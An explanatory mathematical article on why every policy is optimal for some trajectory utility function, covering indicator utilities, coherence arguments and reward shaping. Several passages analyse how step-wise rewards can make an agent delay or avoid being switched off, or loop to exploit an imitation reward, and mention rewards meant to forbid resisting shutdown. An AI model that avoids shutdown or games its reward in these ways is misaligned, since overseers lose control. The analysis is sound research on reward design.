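# Why any policy is optimal for some utility function over trajectories: the construction, its conditions and its edge cases

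## What does it mean to say that any policy is optimal for some utility function?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent maximises expected utility when no other way of acting would have a higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Economists describe consumers and investors as maximising expected utility, and AI researchers describe machines the same way.

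How much we rule out by calling a policy optimal for some utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are sums of money, and someone takes $5 over $10 in the morning but $10 over $5 in the afternoon, the only utility functions that fit both choices are those that rate the two sums equally. If an outcome is instead the complete record of everything the agent saw and did, the morning and afternoon choices lead to different outcomes, which the person may value differently. Every policy then maximises expected utility for some utility function, even the policy of a robot that only twitches. The simplest such function gives 1 to the records in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to all the others.

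Most of the difficulty lies in saying exactly what this claims, so the definitions come first.

### Agents, environments and policies

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation, and the agent responds with an action. For example, a thermostat is an agent whose observations are temperatures and whose actions are turning the heating on or off.

An agent receives an observation o₁, takes an action a₁, receives a second observation o₂, and so on. Let O be the set of possible observations and A the set of possible actions. We assume for now that both sets are finite and that the interaction stops after n rounds. A *history* h is the sequence of observations and actions up to some moment, and a *trajectory* τ is a complete history, o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₙaₙ. If O has p members and A has q, there are (p × q)ⁿ sequences of this form.

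A *policy* π is a rule that specifies how the agent acts at every history where it has to act. A deterministic policy gives one action, π(h). A stochastic policy gives a probability π(a | h) for each action a. The policy may use the whole history, so the agent can have a perfect memory and respond differently to the same observation on different occasions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper about training agents from human feedback, defines a policy in the same way, except that the agent acts before it observes. This difference in order only changes how the steps are labelled.

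The *environment*, written μ, specifies the probability μ(o | h) that observation o comes next after history h. It does not include rewards. A separate *trajectory utility function*, U, assigns one number to each trajectory.

Let the agent follow π in μ. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities along it, the environment's and the policy's in turn:

P(τ) = μ(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × μ(o₂ | o₁a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁a₁o₂) × …

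For a deterministic policy, each π factor is either 1 or 0, so every trajectory in which the agent departs from the policy has probability zero. The *value* of the policy is the expected utility of the trajectory:

V(π) = Σ P(τ) U(τ), with the sum running over all trajectories.

Because the sets are finite, the expected utility is a finite sum of real numbers, so it always exists. This isn't guaranteed in infinite settings. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) studied an agent that is uncertain over an infinite space of hypotheses, including all computable functions. Under de Blanc's assumptions, one of which he concedes may not be very plausible, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined, so there are no values to compare and no policy can be called optimal.

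A policy π is *optimal* for U in a given environment if V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every policy π′. This definition allows ties. π is *uniquely optimal* if every policy that acts differently from π at some reachable history has lower expected utility. A history is *reachable* if it occurs with positive probability under π in that environment.

### A coin and two buttons

The smallest example that shows all of this has one round. A fair coin lands heads (H) or tails (T), and the agent sees the result and presses button 0 or button 1. There are four trajectories: H0, H1, T0 and T1. There are also four deterministic policies. We name each with two digits, the first for the button it presses after heads and the second for the button it presses after tails. For example, policy 01 presses 0 after heads and 1 after tails.

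Each policy gives the four trajectories these probabilities:

| Policy | H0 | H1 | T0 | T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 01 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 10 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The agent cannot influence the coin, so every policy puts half the probability on a heads trajectory and half on a tails trajectory. The agent controls only which of the two heads trajectories and which of the two tails trajectories these are.

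Take a utility function more or less at random: U(H0) = 3, U(H1) = 1, U(T0) = 0, U(T1) = 2. The value of policy 01 is

V(01) = ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

The same sum gives 1.5 for policy 00, 0.5 for policy 10 and 1.5 for policy 11. Randomising does not help, since an agent that sometimes presses 1 after heads sometimes gets a utility of 1 instead of 3. So policy 01 is uniquely optimal.

If we lower U(T1) from 2 to 0, policies 00 and 01 are both worth 1.5 and no policy is worth more, so both are optimal and neither is uniquely optimal. If U instead assigns 7 to all four trajectories, it is a *constant utility function*. Every policy then has value 7, so every policy is optimal, including one that picks its button at random.

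A second toss shows why the definition of "uniquely optimal" mentions reachable histories. With two rounds there are 16 trajectories, and the agent may have to act at ten different histories, two after the first toss and eight after the second (two tosses and one button press). A deterministic policy picks a button for each of the ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. But an agent that follows its policy can reach only six of the ten histories. If the policy presses 0 after a first heads, for example, its instruction for the history "heads, 1, tails" is never used. For any given policy, 16 policies, including itself, agree on the six reachable histories and differ only on the other four. They produce the same behaviour with the same probabilities, so no utility function could separate them, and their differences shouldn't stop a policy from counting as uniquely optimal.

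### The order of the quantifiers

The claim in the title is this:

For every policy π there is a utility function U such that, for every policy π′, V(π) ≥ V(π′).

The U comes after the π and may depend on it. Someone names a policy, and only then does anyone choose the numbers.

Taken literally, the claim is almost trivial, because a constant utility function makes every policy optimal. A more informative version is that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function. In the coin example, policy 10 is uniquely optimal whenever U(H1) > U(H0) and U(T0) > U(T1). One function that satisfies both conditions is the policy's *indicator utility*, which is 1 on H1 and T0 (the two trajectories in which the agent does what policy 10 prescribes) and 0 on H0 and T1. The indicator depends only on the policy, so the same function works in any environment, including one where the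 coin is biased.

The order matters because we fix the policy first and then choose a utility function for it. No single U makes policies 01 and 10 both uniquely optimal, because each would need to have higher utility than the other.

The two inequalities also show how little a policy reveals about a utility function. An observer who knows that the agent follows policy 10, and that this policy is uniquely optimal for the agent's utility function, can conclude that H1 is worth more than H0 and that T0 is worth more than T1. The observer can't tell from this whether H1 is worth more than T0, because the agent never chooses between heads and tails.

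A similar-sounding but different claim is that every utility function has an optimal policy. This is also true when everything is finite, because one of the finitely many deterministic policies must have the highest value, and randomising can at best match it. But this claim is about planning, where the objective is given and the behaviour has to be worked out. For example, given U = (3, 1, 0, 2), planning finds policy 01. The claim doesn't guarantee that a policy picked in advance, such as 10, is optimal for any utility function.

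Fixing the utility function first also makes "this agent maximises expected utility" a claim that could turn out to be false. If U = (3, 1, 0, 2), an agent that follows policy 10 gets an expected utility of 0.5 when it could have had 2.5, so it is not maximising. If the analyst can choose U afterwards, every agent maximises expected utility for some choice of U. This point predates the formal proof. In June 2009, a reader commenting on taw (2009), *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility maximizer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether all possible behaviour could be described as maximising some function under some constraints. Another reader agreed, and said this was why the function should be specified beforehand, since it is always possible to find one that fits the result exactly.

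The claim also implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent. A wire from a coin sensor to a pair of buttons can carry out policy 01 without containing a utility function. A computer can carry out the same policy by storing the numbers 3, 1, 0 and 2, comparing the options after each toss and pressing the better button. Because the two machines have the same policy, they have the same value under every U, so either both are optimal for a given U or neither is. Philosophers use the words "as if" to distinguish behaving like a utility maximiser from calculating utilities internally. For example, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by Bales, examines an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if maximising expected utility, which is a prediction only about their behaviour.

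The gap is especially wide for the indicator utility. Working out whether a trajectory gets a 1 or a 0 requires checking what the policy would have done at every step. A machine that actually chose its actions using this function would therefore need a copy of the policy, and that copy would already determine the action before the machine evaluated the utility.

### Where the construction comes from

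The indicator construction appears in a draft of Dewey (2011), *Learning What to Value*, a paper on how to design extremely intelligent agents whose goals suit humans. Tyler (2011) linked to the draft in a Usenet thread of the same name on 25 April and called it one of the most important recent papers on the philosophy of machine intelligence.

The construction began as Dewey's explanation for why there is no theorem about how O-maximizers behave. Dewey's draft distinguishes O-maximizers, which apply a utility function of their own to the history of their interaction with the world, from reward maximisers, which try to collect as much as possible of a reward signal that arrives from outside. An appendix argues that very intelligent reward maximisers share a characteristic, and bad, pattern of behaviour. There is no matching theorem for O-maximizers because "any agents can be written in O-maximizer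 form", so the class contains every agent and has no characteristic behaviour. The proof, which Dewey introduces with the word "trivially", takes an arbitrary agent and defines a utility that is 1 if each action in the history is the one this agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The proof is in the draft of Dewey's paper. Dewey had to cut four pages for the conference proceedings, and the reworked version omits the proof and renames the agents "observation-utility maximizers".

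In 2018, Leike and colleagues used a similar construction, but they started from a set of acceptable histories, whereas Dewey started from a policy. They wanted to show that a suitable reward function could in principle rule out a list of unwanted behaviours, such as resisting being switched off or cheating when unsupervised. The set contains every history in which the agent avoids all the behaviours on the list. If the set isn't empty, the reward function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in the set. They conclude that every optimal policy then stays within the set with probability 1. They add that whether a learned model could represent such a reward function in practice, or learn it from a reasonable amount of data, is a separate question.

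The argument requires a policy that stays inside the collection whatever the environment does, which is slightly stronger than requiring the collection to be nonempty. Suppose that in the coin example the only acceptable trajectory is H1. The coin lands tails half the time, and then no button gives an acceptable trajectory, so the best any policy can do is succeed with probability ½. Dewey's version meets the requirement because its collection consists of exactly the trajectories in which the agent follows a given policy, and an agent can always follow its policy.

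Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the point well known in a 2018 essay. Shah assigned utility step by step, giving 1 for each action that matches the policy, and did not present the idea as new. Shah used it to argue that theorems about rational choice do not, on their own, show that advanced AI must pursue goals. By the time Grace published *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* in 2021, the objection was associated with Shah.

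Grace states the premise as the claim that any observable sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. This is weaker than the claim about policies, because a sequence of behaviour is only what the agent did, while a policy also covers what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. An observer who sees heads followed by button 0 has seen one trajectory, which is consistent with both policy 00 and policy 01. The claim about policies is that even when the whole policy is specified, including every hypothetical response, some utility function makes it optimal.

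## How is the utility function built for a deterministic policy?

Take a deterministic policy π and sort the trajectories into two groups. A trajectory o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₙaₙ belongs to the set C(π) if every action in it is the one π prescribes at that point:

a₁ = π(o₁), a₂ = π(o₁a₁o₂), and so on up to aₙ.

A trajectory is outside C(π) if the agent departs from π even once, even at the last step. The indicator utility U is 1 on C(π) and 0 elsewhere.

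C(π) contains exactly one trajectory for each sequence of observations, because π and the observations together determine every action. With p possible observations and q possible actions at each step, C(π) contains pⁿ of the (p × q)ⁿ possible trajectories, or one in qⁿ. If an agent presses one of two buttons after each of 20 coin tosses, about one trajectory in a million is in C(π).

With a single toss we can list everything. Policy 01 presses 0 after heads and 1 after tails, so C(01) contains H0 and T1. The four deterministic policies then score as follows with a fair coin:

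| Policy | Trajectories it can produce | Which of these are in C(01) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | H0, T0 | H0 | ½ |
| 01 | H0, T1 | both | 1 |
| 10 | H1, T0 | neither | 0 |
| 11 | H1, T1 | T1 | ½ |

### The proof

We want to show that V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every policy π′, including policies that randomise. This takes two steps.

No policy has a value above 1, because a policy's value is a weighted average of U(τ) over trajectories, and U(τ) is never greater than 1.

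The policy π has value V(π) = 1. Every trajectory outside C(π) includes an action that π takes with probability 0, so the trajectory itself has probability 0. All the probability therefore falls on trajectories inside C(π), where U is 1.

The argument also works in models with more structure, such as the one in the survey *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), where the world has hidden states that the agent never sees directly. A trajectory's probability there is a longer product, but it still includes one factor π(a | h) for each action, so the trajectory still has probability zero if the policy gives any of its actions probability zero.

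### What a departure costs

Since U is only ever 1 or 0, the expected utility of a policy is just the probability that its trajectory ends up in C(π). A trajectory is outside C(π) exactly when at least one action departs from π. So for any rival π′,

V(π′) = 1 − (the probability that π′ ever departs from π).

We can calculate that probability by asking where the first departure happens. It can only happen at a history h where the agent has followed π so far, and it can only happen once per trajectory, so the probabilities add up:

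P(departure) = Σ P′(h) × (1 − π′(π(h) | h)).

The sum runs over all histories at which the agent has followed π so far and has to act next. P′(h) is the probability of reaching h under π′, and the term in brackets is the probability that π′ then does something other than π(h). Suppose a rival to policy 01 always presses 1 after tails, but presses 0 only 90% of the time after heads. It departs from 01 with probability ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, so its value is 0.95.

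The formula also implies that π is the only optimal policy, up to differences at histories π can never reach. Suppose π′ acts differently from π at some history that π can reach. The two policies act identically until the first point along that history where they differ, so π′ reaches that point with the same positive probability as π, and then has a positive probability of departing from π. The sum is therefore positive, and V(π′) is less than 1. If π′ agrees with π at every history π can reach, it never departs, so it behaves identically to π and also has value 1.

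Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a stricter definition, under which an optimal policy must achieve the best possible value from every history, including those it would never reach. π meets this definition too. If the agent has followed π so far, continuing to follow it gives a utility of 1. If the agent has already deviated from π, the utility will be 0 whatever it does next, so π is as good as any other policy.

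*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves, for a more general model in which preferences need not come from numbers, that a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only actions from a certain "optimal action set" at each attainable history. For the indicator utility, the set at history h contains only π(h) if the agent has followed π so far, and every available action otherwise.

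So all departures are equally bad once they happen. A policy that presses the wrong button on the first toss and then follows π for the next nineteen has value 0, and so does a policy that presses the wrong button all twenty times. Scoring each step separately would rank them differently, as the next section discusses. A policy's expected utility is the probability that it never departs from π, so a policy that rarely departs scores almost as well as π. With ten tosses, for example, a rival could copy π except that it presses the other button at the end if all ten tosses came up heads. This happens once in 1,024 runs on average, so the rival's value is 1,023/1,024, slightly less than 0.001 below π's. An observer who watched the rival for 100 runs would have about a 91% chance of never seeing it depart from π.

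No utility function with values between 0 and 1 separates the two policies by more than the indicator does. The policies produce identical results except after a history that has probability 1/1,024, so their average utilities can differ by at most 1/1,024, and the indicator achieves this gap. Multiplying all the utilities by a thousand would increase the gap to almost 1, but it would also increase the difference between the best and worst trajectories by the same factor. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine states for preferences over lotteries, determines a utility function only up to this kind of rescaling and the addition of a constant. The gap therefore matters only relative to the range of utilities, and here it is about a tenth of a percent of that range.

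### One function for every environment

At no point in the proof did we use the values of the environment's probabilities μ(o | h). We only needed them to be probabilities. The same U therefore makes π optimal in any environment, even one with a strange coin whose bias depends on which buttons the agent has pressed. The full statement is:

For every deterministic policy π, there is a utility function U such that, in every environment μ, V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every policy π′.

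This is stronger than saying that for every policy and every environment we can find a suitable utility function, because here we choose U before we know the environment.

For most utility functions that people care about, the optimal policy depends on the environment. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and then sees whether a lamp lights up, and the utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Pressing 0 is optimal if the lamp is wired to button 0, and the worst choice if it is wired to button 1. No single policy is optimal under both wirings unless the agent gets some clue about which one it faces. But if U is the indicator of the policy "always press 0", then pressing 0 is optimal under either wiring, because U doesn't depend on the lamp.

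How far other policies fall short depends on the environment. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, policy 01 still has value 1 under its own indicator, but policy 00 scores 0.9 and policy 11 scores 0.1. If the coin always lands heads, policy 00 also scores 1, because the one history where it differs from policy 01 can no longer occur.

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes two ways a strategy can satisfy a condition in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making choices in a world with chance. A strategy satisfies a condition *almost surely* if the condition holds with probability 1, and *surely* if it holds for every outcome the strategy allows, regardless of probability. The policy π stays in C(π) *surely*, because only the agent's own actions can take it out of C(π). Even an adversary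 who knew π and chose every observation couldn't force the agent out.

This assumes that the recorded action is the one the policy chose, which our definitions guarantee. If a faulty button could change a 0 to a 1 before it was recorded, an agent could follow π and still end up outside C(π).

Because one U works in every environment, π is also optimal whether or not the agent has an accurate picture of its surroundings. Levine separates an agent's world-model from the world itself, using the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as its destination. If the drone's utility function rewards successful deliveries, flying to the highway is optimal according to the map but a bad idea in reality. Under the indicator utility for the drone's policy, flying to the highway is optimal both according to the map and in reality. No behaviour the policy produces therefore counts as an error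 caused by false beliefs under this utility function.

This may seem to conflict with results in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Amin and Singh, shows that if the reward depends on which of d states the agent is in, and the observer can choose any environments, then observing the agent in a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε) is enough to identify its reward function to within ε. Yet the indicator utility also fits the agent's behaviour in all of those environments.

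Amin and Singh restrict what the goal can be. Their agent values states and acts to reach the good ones. If it turns left when the charger is on the left, and right when the charger is on the right, this is evidence that it values the charger. Under the indicator utility, both turns are just what π prescribes given what the agent has observed, and this utility would fit equally well if the agent always turned away from the charger. A reward on states could fit that behaviour only if the agent valued being somewhere else. So additional environments help to narrow down the goal when we have already ruled out utility functions like the indicator, but we can't use those environments to rule out the indicator itself.

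Amin and Singh's result also depends on the agent being good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a policy into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour well or badly. One of their example reward functions is similar to the indicator utility. It gives 1 for taking the action π prescribes in the current state and 0 for any other action. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will follow π. So will a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, if we reverse the sign of the reward. A third planner could ignore rewards and simply follow π, in which case the reward could be 0 everywhere. We couldn't tell these three agents apart even if we watched them in every possible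 environment, although the first two want opposite things and the third may want nothing.

### Rewarding a single trajectory

People often state the result in terms of what an agent actually did. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace uses a utility function that rates the agent's actual history above every other. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Rohin Shah's essay, extends the idea to objects, so that everything in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

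Let τ* be one trajectory that π can produce, and let U be 1 on τ* and 0 on every other trajectory. The value of any policy is then the probability that it produces τ*, which is the product of two factors. The first factor, m, is the product of the environment's probabilities for the observations in τ*, and it is the same for every policy. The second is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in τ*, and it is at most 1. So no policy can have a value above m. Since π is deterministic and can produce τ*, it gives probability 1 to each of these actions, so its value is m and it is optimal.

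But other policies are usually optimal too. If π is policy 01 and τ* is the trajectory H0, policies 01 and 00 both score ½, because both press 0 after heads, and what they do after tails doesn't affect whether H0 occurs. Policies 10 and 11 score 0. With two tosses, there are more ties. If τ* is "heads, 0, heads, 0", only two of a policy's ten instructions matter, so all 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies that share those two instructions are optimal. Under the indicator of C(π), only the 16 policies that behave identically to π are optimal.

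The indicator of C(π) is the sum of the single-trajectory indicators for the trajectories in C(π). This gives a second proof that π is optimal, because π maximises every term and therefore the sum. In the coin example, the indicator of C(01) is the indicator of H0 plus the indicator of T1. Policies 00 and 01 are best for H0, and policies 01 and 11 are best for T1, so 01 is the only deterministic policy that is best for both.

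In a deterministic environment, each policy produces only one trajectory, and any policy that produces τ* behaves exactly like π. The utility function therefore only needs to rank τ* above every other trajectory. Shah discusses this case in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to explain why a theorem about preferences constrains observed behaviour so little. If all we see is the agent choosing one history over others, we can simply rank the chosen history higher.

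When outcomes depend on chance, ranking the actual history highest isn't enough to make the policy optimal. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. A utility function that gives 10 to winning, 9 to not buying a ticket and 0 to buying one and losing ranks the actual history highest. But if the chance of winning is under 90%, not buying has higher expected utility. The single-trajectory indicator avoids this problem by giving 0 to both of the other outcomes. Not buying then has an expected utility of 0, so buying is optimal however small the chance of winning.

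### When is a set of acceptable histories enough?

Leike and colleagues require only that the set of acceptable histories isn't empty, but the coin example showed that this isn't enough. If H0 is the only acceptable trajectory, the best policies for its indicator, 00 and 01, produce it only half the time. Choosing a different reward function wouldn't help, because no policy can do better.

The argument requires that some policy can stay in the set with probability 1. Such a policy has an expected utility of 1 under the set's indicator function, which is the maximum. Any policy with any chance of leaving the set scores less than 1, so it isn't optimal. If no policy can stay in the set with certainty, the indicator still has optimal policies, but they are the ones most likely to end up inside the set.

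*The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) lists three versions of this requirement. A set of paths can be sure winning (some strategy allows only paths in the set), almost-sure winning (some strategy stays in the set with probability 1), or limit-sure winning (strategies can make the probability of staying in the set as close to 1 as we like). These can differ in general, but *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that they coincide for safety objectives, where the aim is never to leave a given set of states. With finitely many rounds, we can treat each history as a state and call it safe unless it is a finished trajectory outside the acceptable set, so all three versions are equivalent in a given environment.

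For the guarantee to hold in every environment, the acceptable set must contain all of C(π) for at least one deterministic policy π. An agent following π then stays inside the set whatever it observes. If the set contains no such C(π), then for every policy some sequence of observations could take the agent outside it, and this happens with positive probability in an environment where every observation is always possible. For one coin toss, there are 15 nonempty sets of trajectories. Nine meet the condition because they include at least one heads trajectory and at least one tails trajectory. The other six contain only heads trajectories or only tails trajectories.

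How much this matters for Leike and colleagues depends on which histories are in the set. If a history's acceptability depends only on the agent's choices, and an acceptable choice is always available, the condition holds. If acceptability also depends on luck, the condition may not hold. One of their examples of an unacceptable outcome is a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. Suppose that any ingredient might be mislabelled and the robot cannot check. If the acceptable histories are those where the robot makes dinner and poisons nobody, no policy can guarantee one. We could fix this by also accepting histories where the robot makes nothing. Some policy then stays in the set with probability 1, and so does every optimal policy, but the robot can only do this by never cooking.

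## Does it matter whether utility is given step by step or for the whole history?

Under the indicator utility, a trajectory with one departure from π gets the same utility as one with twenty. Shah's version instead gives each step 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise. We call the total over a trajectory the *match score*. If each match gets 0 and each departure gets −1, we call the total the *departure score*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses rewards of 0 and −1 in this way, for policies that may randomise.

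If every interaction lasts exactly n steps, all three functions make π uniquely optimal. The highest possible utilities are 1 for the indicator, n for the match score and 0 for the departure score. π reaches each of these with certainty, and a policy with any chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility under all three functions.

With a fixed number of steps, the match score and the departure score are almost the same function. Matches and departures add up to n, so

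match score = n + departure score.

Adding n to every trajectory's utility adds n to every policy's value, so the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

The indicator can rank policies other than π differently from the other two, because they depend on how often the agent departs from π and the indicator depends only on whether it ever does. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed 20 times. Policy A follows π on all 20 tosses if the first is heads, and presses the wrong button on all 20 if the first is tails. Policy B always presses the wrong button on the first toss and follows π on the remaining 19. The indicator ranks A higher, with an expected utility of ½ for A and 0 for B, but the match score ranks B higher, with 10 for A and 19 for B.

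The match score also makes rare departures harder to notice. The rival that departs only at the end of a run of ten heads has an expected utility 1/1,024 lower than π's under both functions. But the match score runs from 0 to 10, so the gap is ten times smaller relative to the range of utilities than it is under the indicator.

### When actions can end the interaction

If an interaction can stop early, because a robot breaks or a program quits, trajectories can have different lengths, and the utility function must cover the short ones too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) face the same requirement in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which covers a general theory of agents with utility functions over histories. If they interpret an agent's beliefs as allowing for its death, they must assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones.

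Let T be the number of steps a trajectory lasts. Matches and departures now add up to T, so

match score = T + departure score.

The trajectory length T can vary. If it varies only by chance, π is still optimal, because no policy's expected number of matches can exceed the average length, and π's equals it. But if the agent's actions affect T, each extra step can add 1 to the match score, so the agent may score higher by departing from π to prolong the trajectory.

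A commenter on Shah's essay, who co-wrote the reward modelling paper by Leike and colleagues, raised this problem. The commenter wrote that the agent should get 0 on all future steps once it departs from the policy, because otherwise it might take other actions to get more utility later, for example by avoiding states that end the interaction. Shah agreed and replied that the essay's construction assumed an interaction that never ends, where either version works given some way of handling infinite sums.

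A machine with two actions is enough to show the flaw. "Off" ends the interaction and "wait" continues it, for at most three steps. The policy π switches the machine off at step 1. It also has an instruction in case the machine is still running later, which is to wait. There are four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Indicator | Match score | Departure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
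| wait, off | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| wait, wait, off | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| wait, wait, wait | 0 | 2 | −1 |

π produces the first trajectory. A rival that always waits produces the last one. The rival departs from π at step 1 and then matches it twice, so under the match score it gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, against 1 for π. Under the indicator π wins by 1 to 0, and under the departure score it wins by 0 to −1.

Discounting can remove the problem, but only if it is steep. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. π still has a match score of 1, and the rival has γ + γ², so the rival scores higher when γ is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If the machine can run for more steps, the rival can collect more matches, and the threshold falls towards ½. At γ = ½ or below, π scores higher in any finite interaction, because all the later matches together count for less than the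 one the rival gives up. But the tenth step then counts for at most 1/512 as much as the first.

The flaw doesn't affect the claim that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function. The indicator and the departure score both still work, because their maximum values, 1 and 0, don't depend on how long the interaction lasts. They also keep the stronger property that the same function works in every environment. The match score loses this property, though it makes π uniquely optimal again if someone disconnects the off button, so that every interaction lasts three steps whatever the agent presses.

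The commenter's repair also works. It gives the agent 1 for each step before it first departs from π, and 0 from that step onwards. A rival policy collects the same amount as π until it first departs, after which it collects nothing while π collects at least 1 more.

This argument works because an agent that has followed π so far can always continue to follow it. With a wider set of acceptable histories, the agent may reach a point where no acceptable action remains. Suppose that switching off at once is acceptable, and so is waiting for two steps, but every action at step 3 is unacceptable. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step where its history so far is acceptable, it gets 1 in total for switching off and 2 for waiting. The optimal policy then leaves the acceptable set with certainty, even though another policy could have stayed inside it. The reward function suggested by Leike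 and colleagues, which gives reward every few steps, can have this problem if interactions can end early. Giving the reward only once, at the end, avoids the problem.

### Why adding a constant changes the best policy

The match score and the departure score differ by exactly 1 per step. More generally, we could give c for each match and c − 1 for each departure. The total is then

cT − (the number of departures).

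If c is positive, the agent gets a bonus for lasting longer. A policy that switches off at once scores c, while a rival that departs from the policy once and then matches it until step n scores nc − 1. The rival wins if (n − 1)c > 1. A bonus of 0.1 per step is therefore harmless in a short interaction, but the rival wins once the agent can run for 12 steps.

If c is negative, the problem reverses. With c = −1, a match scores −1 and a departure scores −2. If the policy is to wait for three steps, following it scores −3, but switching off immediately scores −2. Only c = 0, which gives the departure score, works for every policy and every length.

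Adding the same constant to the utility of every *trajectory* does not change which policies are optimal, but adding a constant at every step can, because it adds more to long trajectories than to short ones. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes the consequence for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards at each step. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to finish as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it optimal to delay finishing.

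We can check this in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before giving any reward. The first step has weight ½, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always taking action 1 has value 1, and always taking action 2 has value ⅔. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the values become 0 and ⅓, so action 2 becomes the better choice.

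De Asis and colleagues wanted to subtract the average reward, which can speed up learning, without changing which policies are best. They treat an interaction that has ended as if it continued forever in one repeating state, and subtract the average reward there too. The same idea fixes the match score. We can pad every short trajectory to length n with dummy steps and count each dummy step as a match. In the three-step example, π then scores 3 and the rival that always waits scores 2.

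Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a related result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* about agents that know their environment and maximise total reward. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 at every later step. If all rewards are zero or more, and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

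The departure score uses only 0 and −1, but it doesn't give π's agent a reason to end the interaction early. Following π scores 0, which is the maximum, and ending the interaction when π prescribes something else scores −1.

### The same flaw in imitation learning

The match score's problem has come up in practice in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the program's, and the program gets a higher reward for steps that resemble the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) points out that one common formula for this reward is never negative, while the reward after the task ends is implicitly 0. The program can therefore earn more by moving in loops near the expert's path than by finishing the task.

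Their example has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal. A looping learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. If we count the moves that match the expert's choices, the expert gets 2 and the loop gets 3, because only the step back differs. With discounting, the loop scores higher when γ + γ² > 1, the same condition as for the machine that should have switched itself off.

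Kostrikov and colleagues use the rewards that an ideally trained classifier would give: about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and close to 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the expert's behaviour isn't optimal for the reward meant to teach that behaviour. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, which can make the learner finish too early. Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the end as well, instead of leaving it at 0.

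*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. Either can make a bad algorithm look good on a task that rewards it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, therefore includes two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode, and every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

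### What happens after a departure?

The policy π is optimal from the start under both the indicator and the departure score, but the two differ once the agent has made a mistake. Suppose the machine in the three-step example waited at step 1, when π prescribed switching off. Under the indicator, all three ways of continuing give 0, so it no longer matters what the machine does. Under the departure score, waiting twice more gives a total of −1 and switching off at either later step gives −2, so the best continuation is to wait, as π prescribes.

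The same reasoning works at any history. Departures that have already happened contribute a fixed penalty. Following π from then on adds nothing to this penalty, and any other action adds at least 1. The stricter definition of optimality in Leike's thesis covers every history. Under the indicator, π meets this definition, but so does any policy that follows π until the first departure and behaves arbitrarily afterwards. Under the departure score, only π meets it.

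*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a similar result for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Given a set of allowed actions for each state, the reward is 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. The optimal policies are then exactly those that take only allowed actions in every state.

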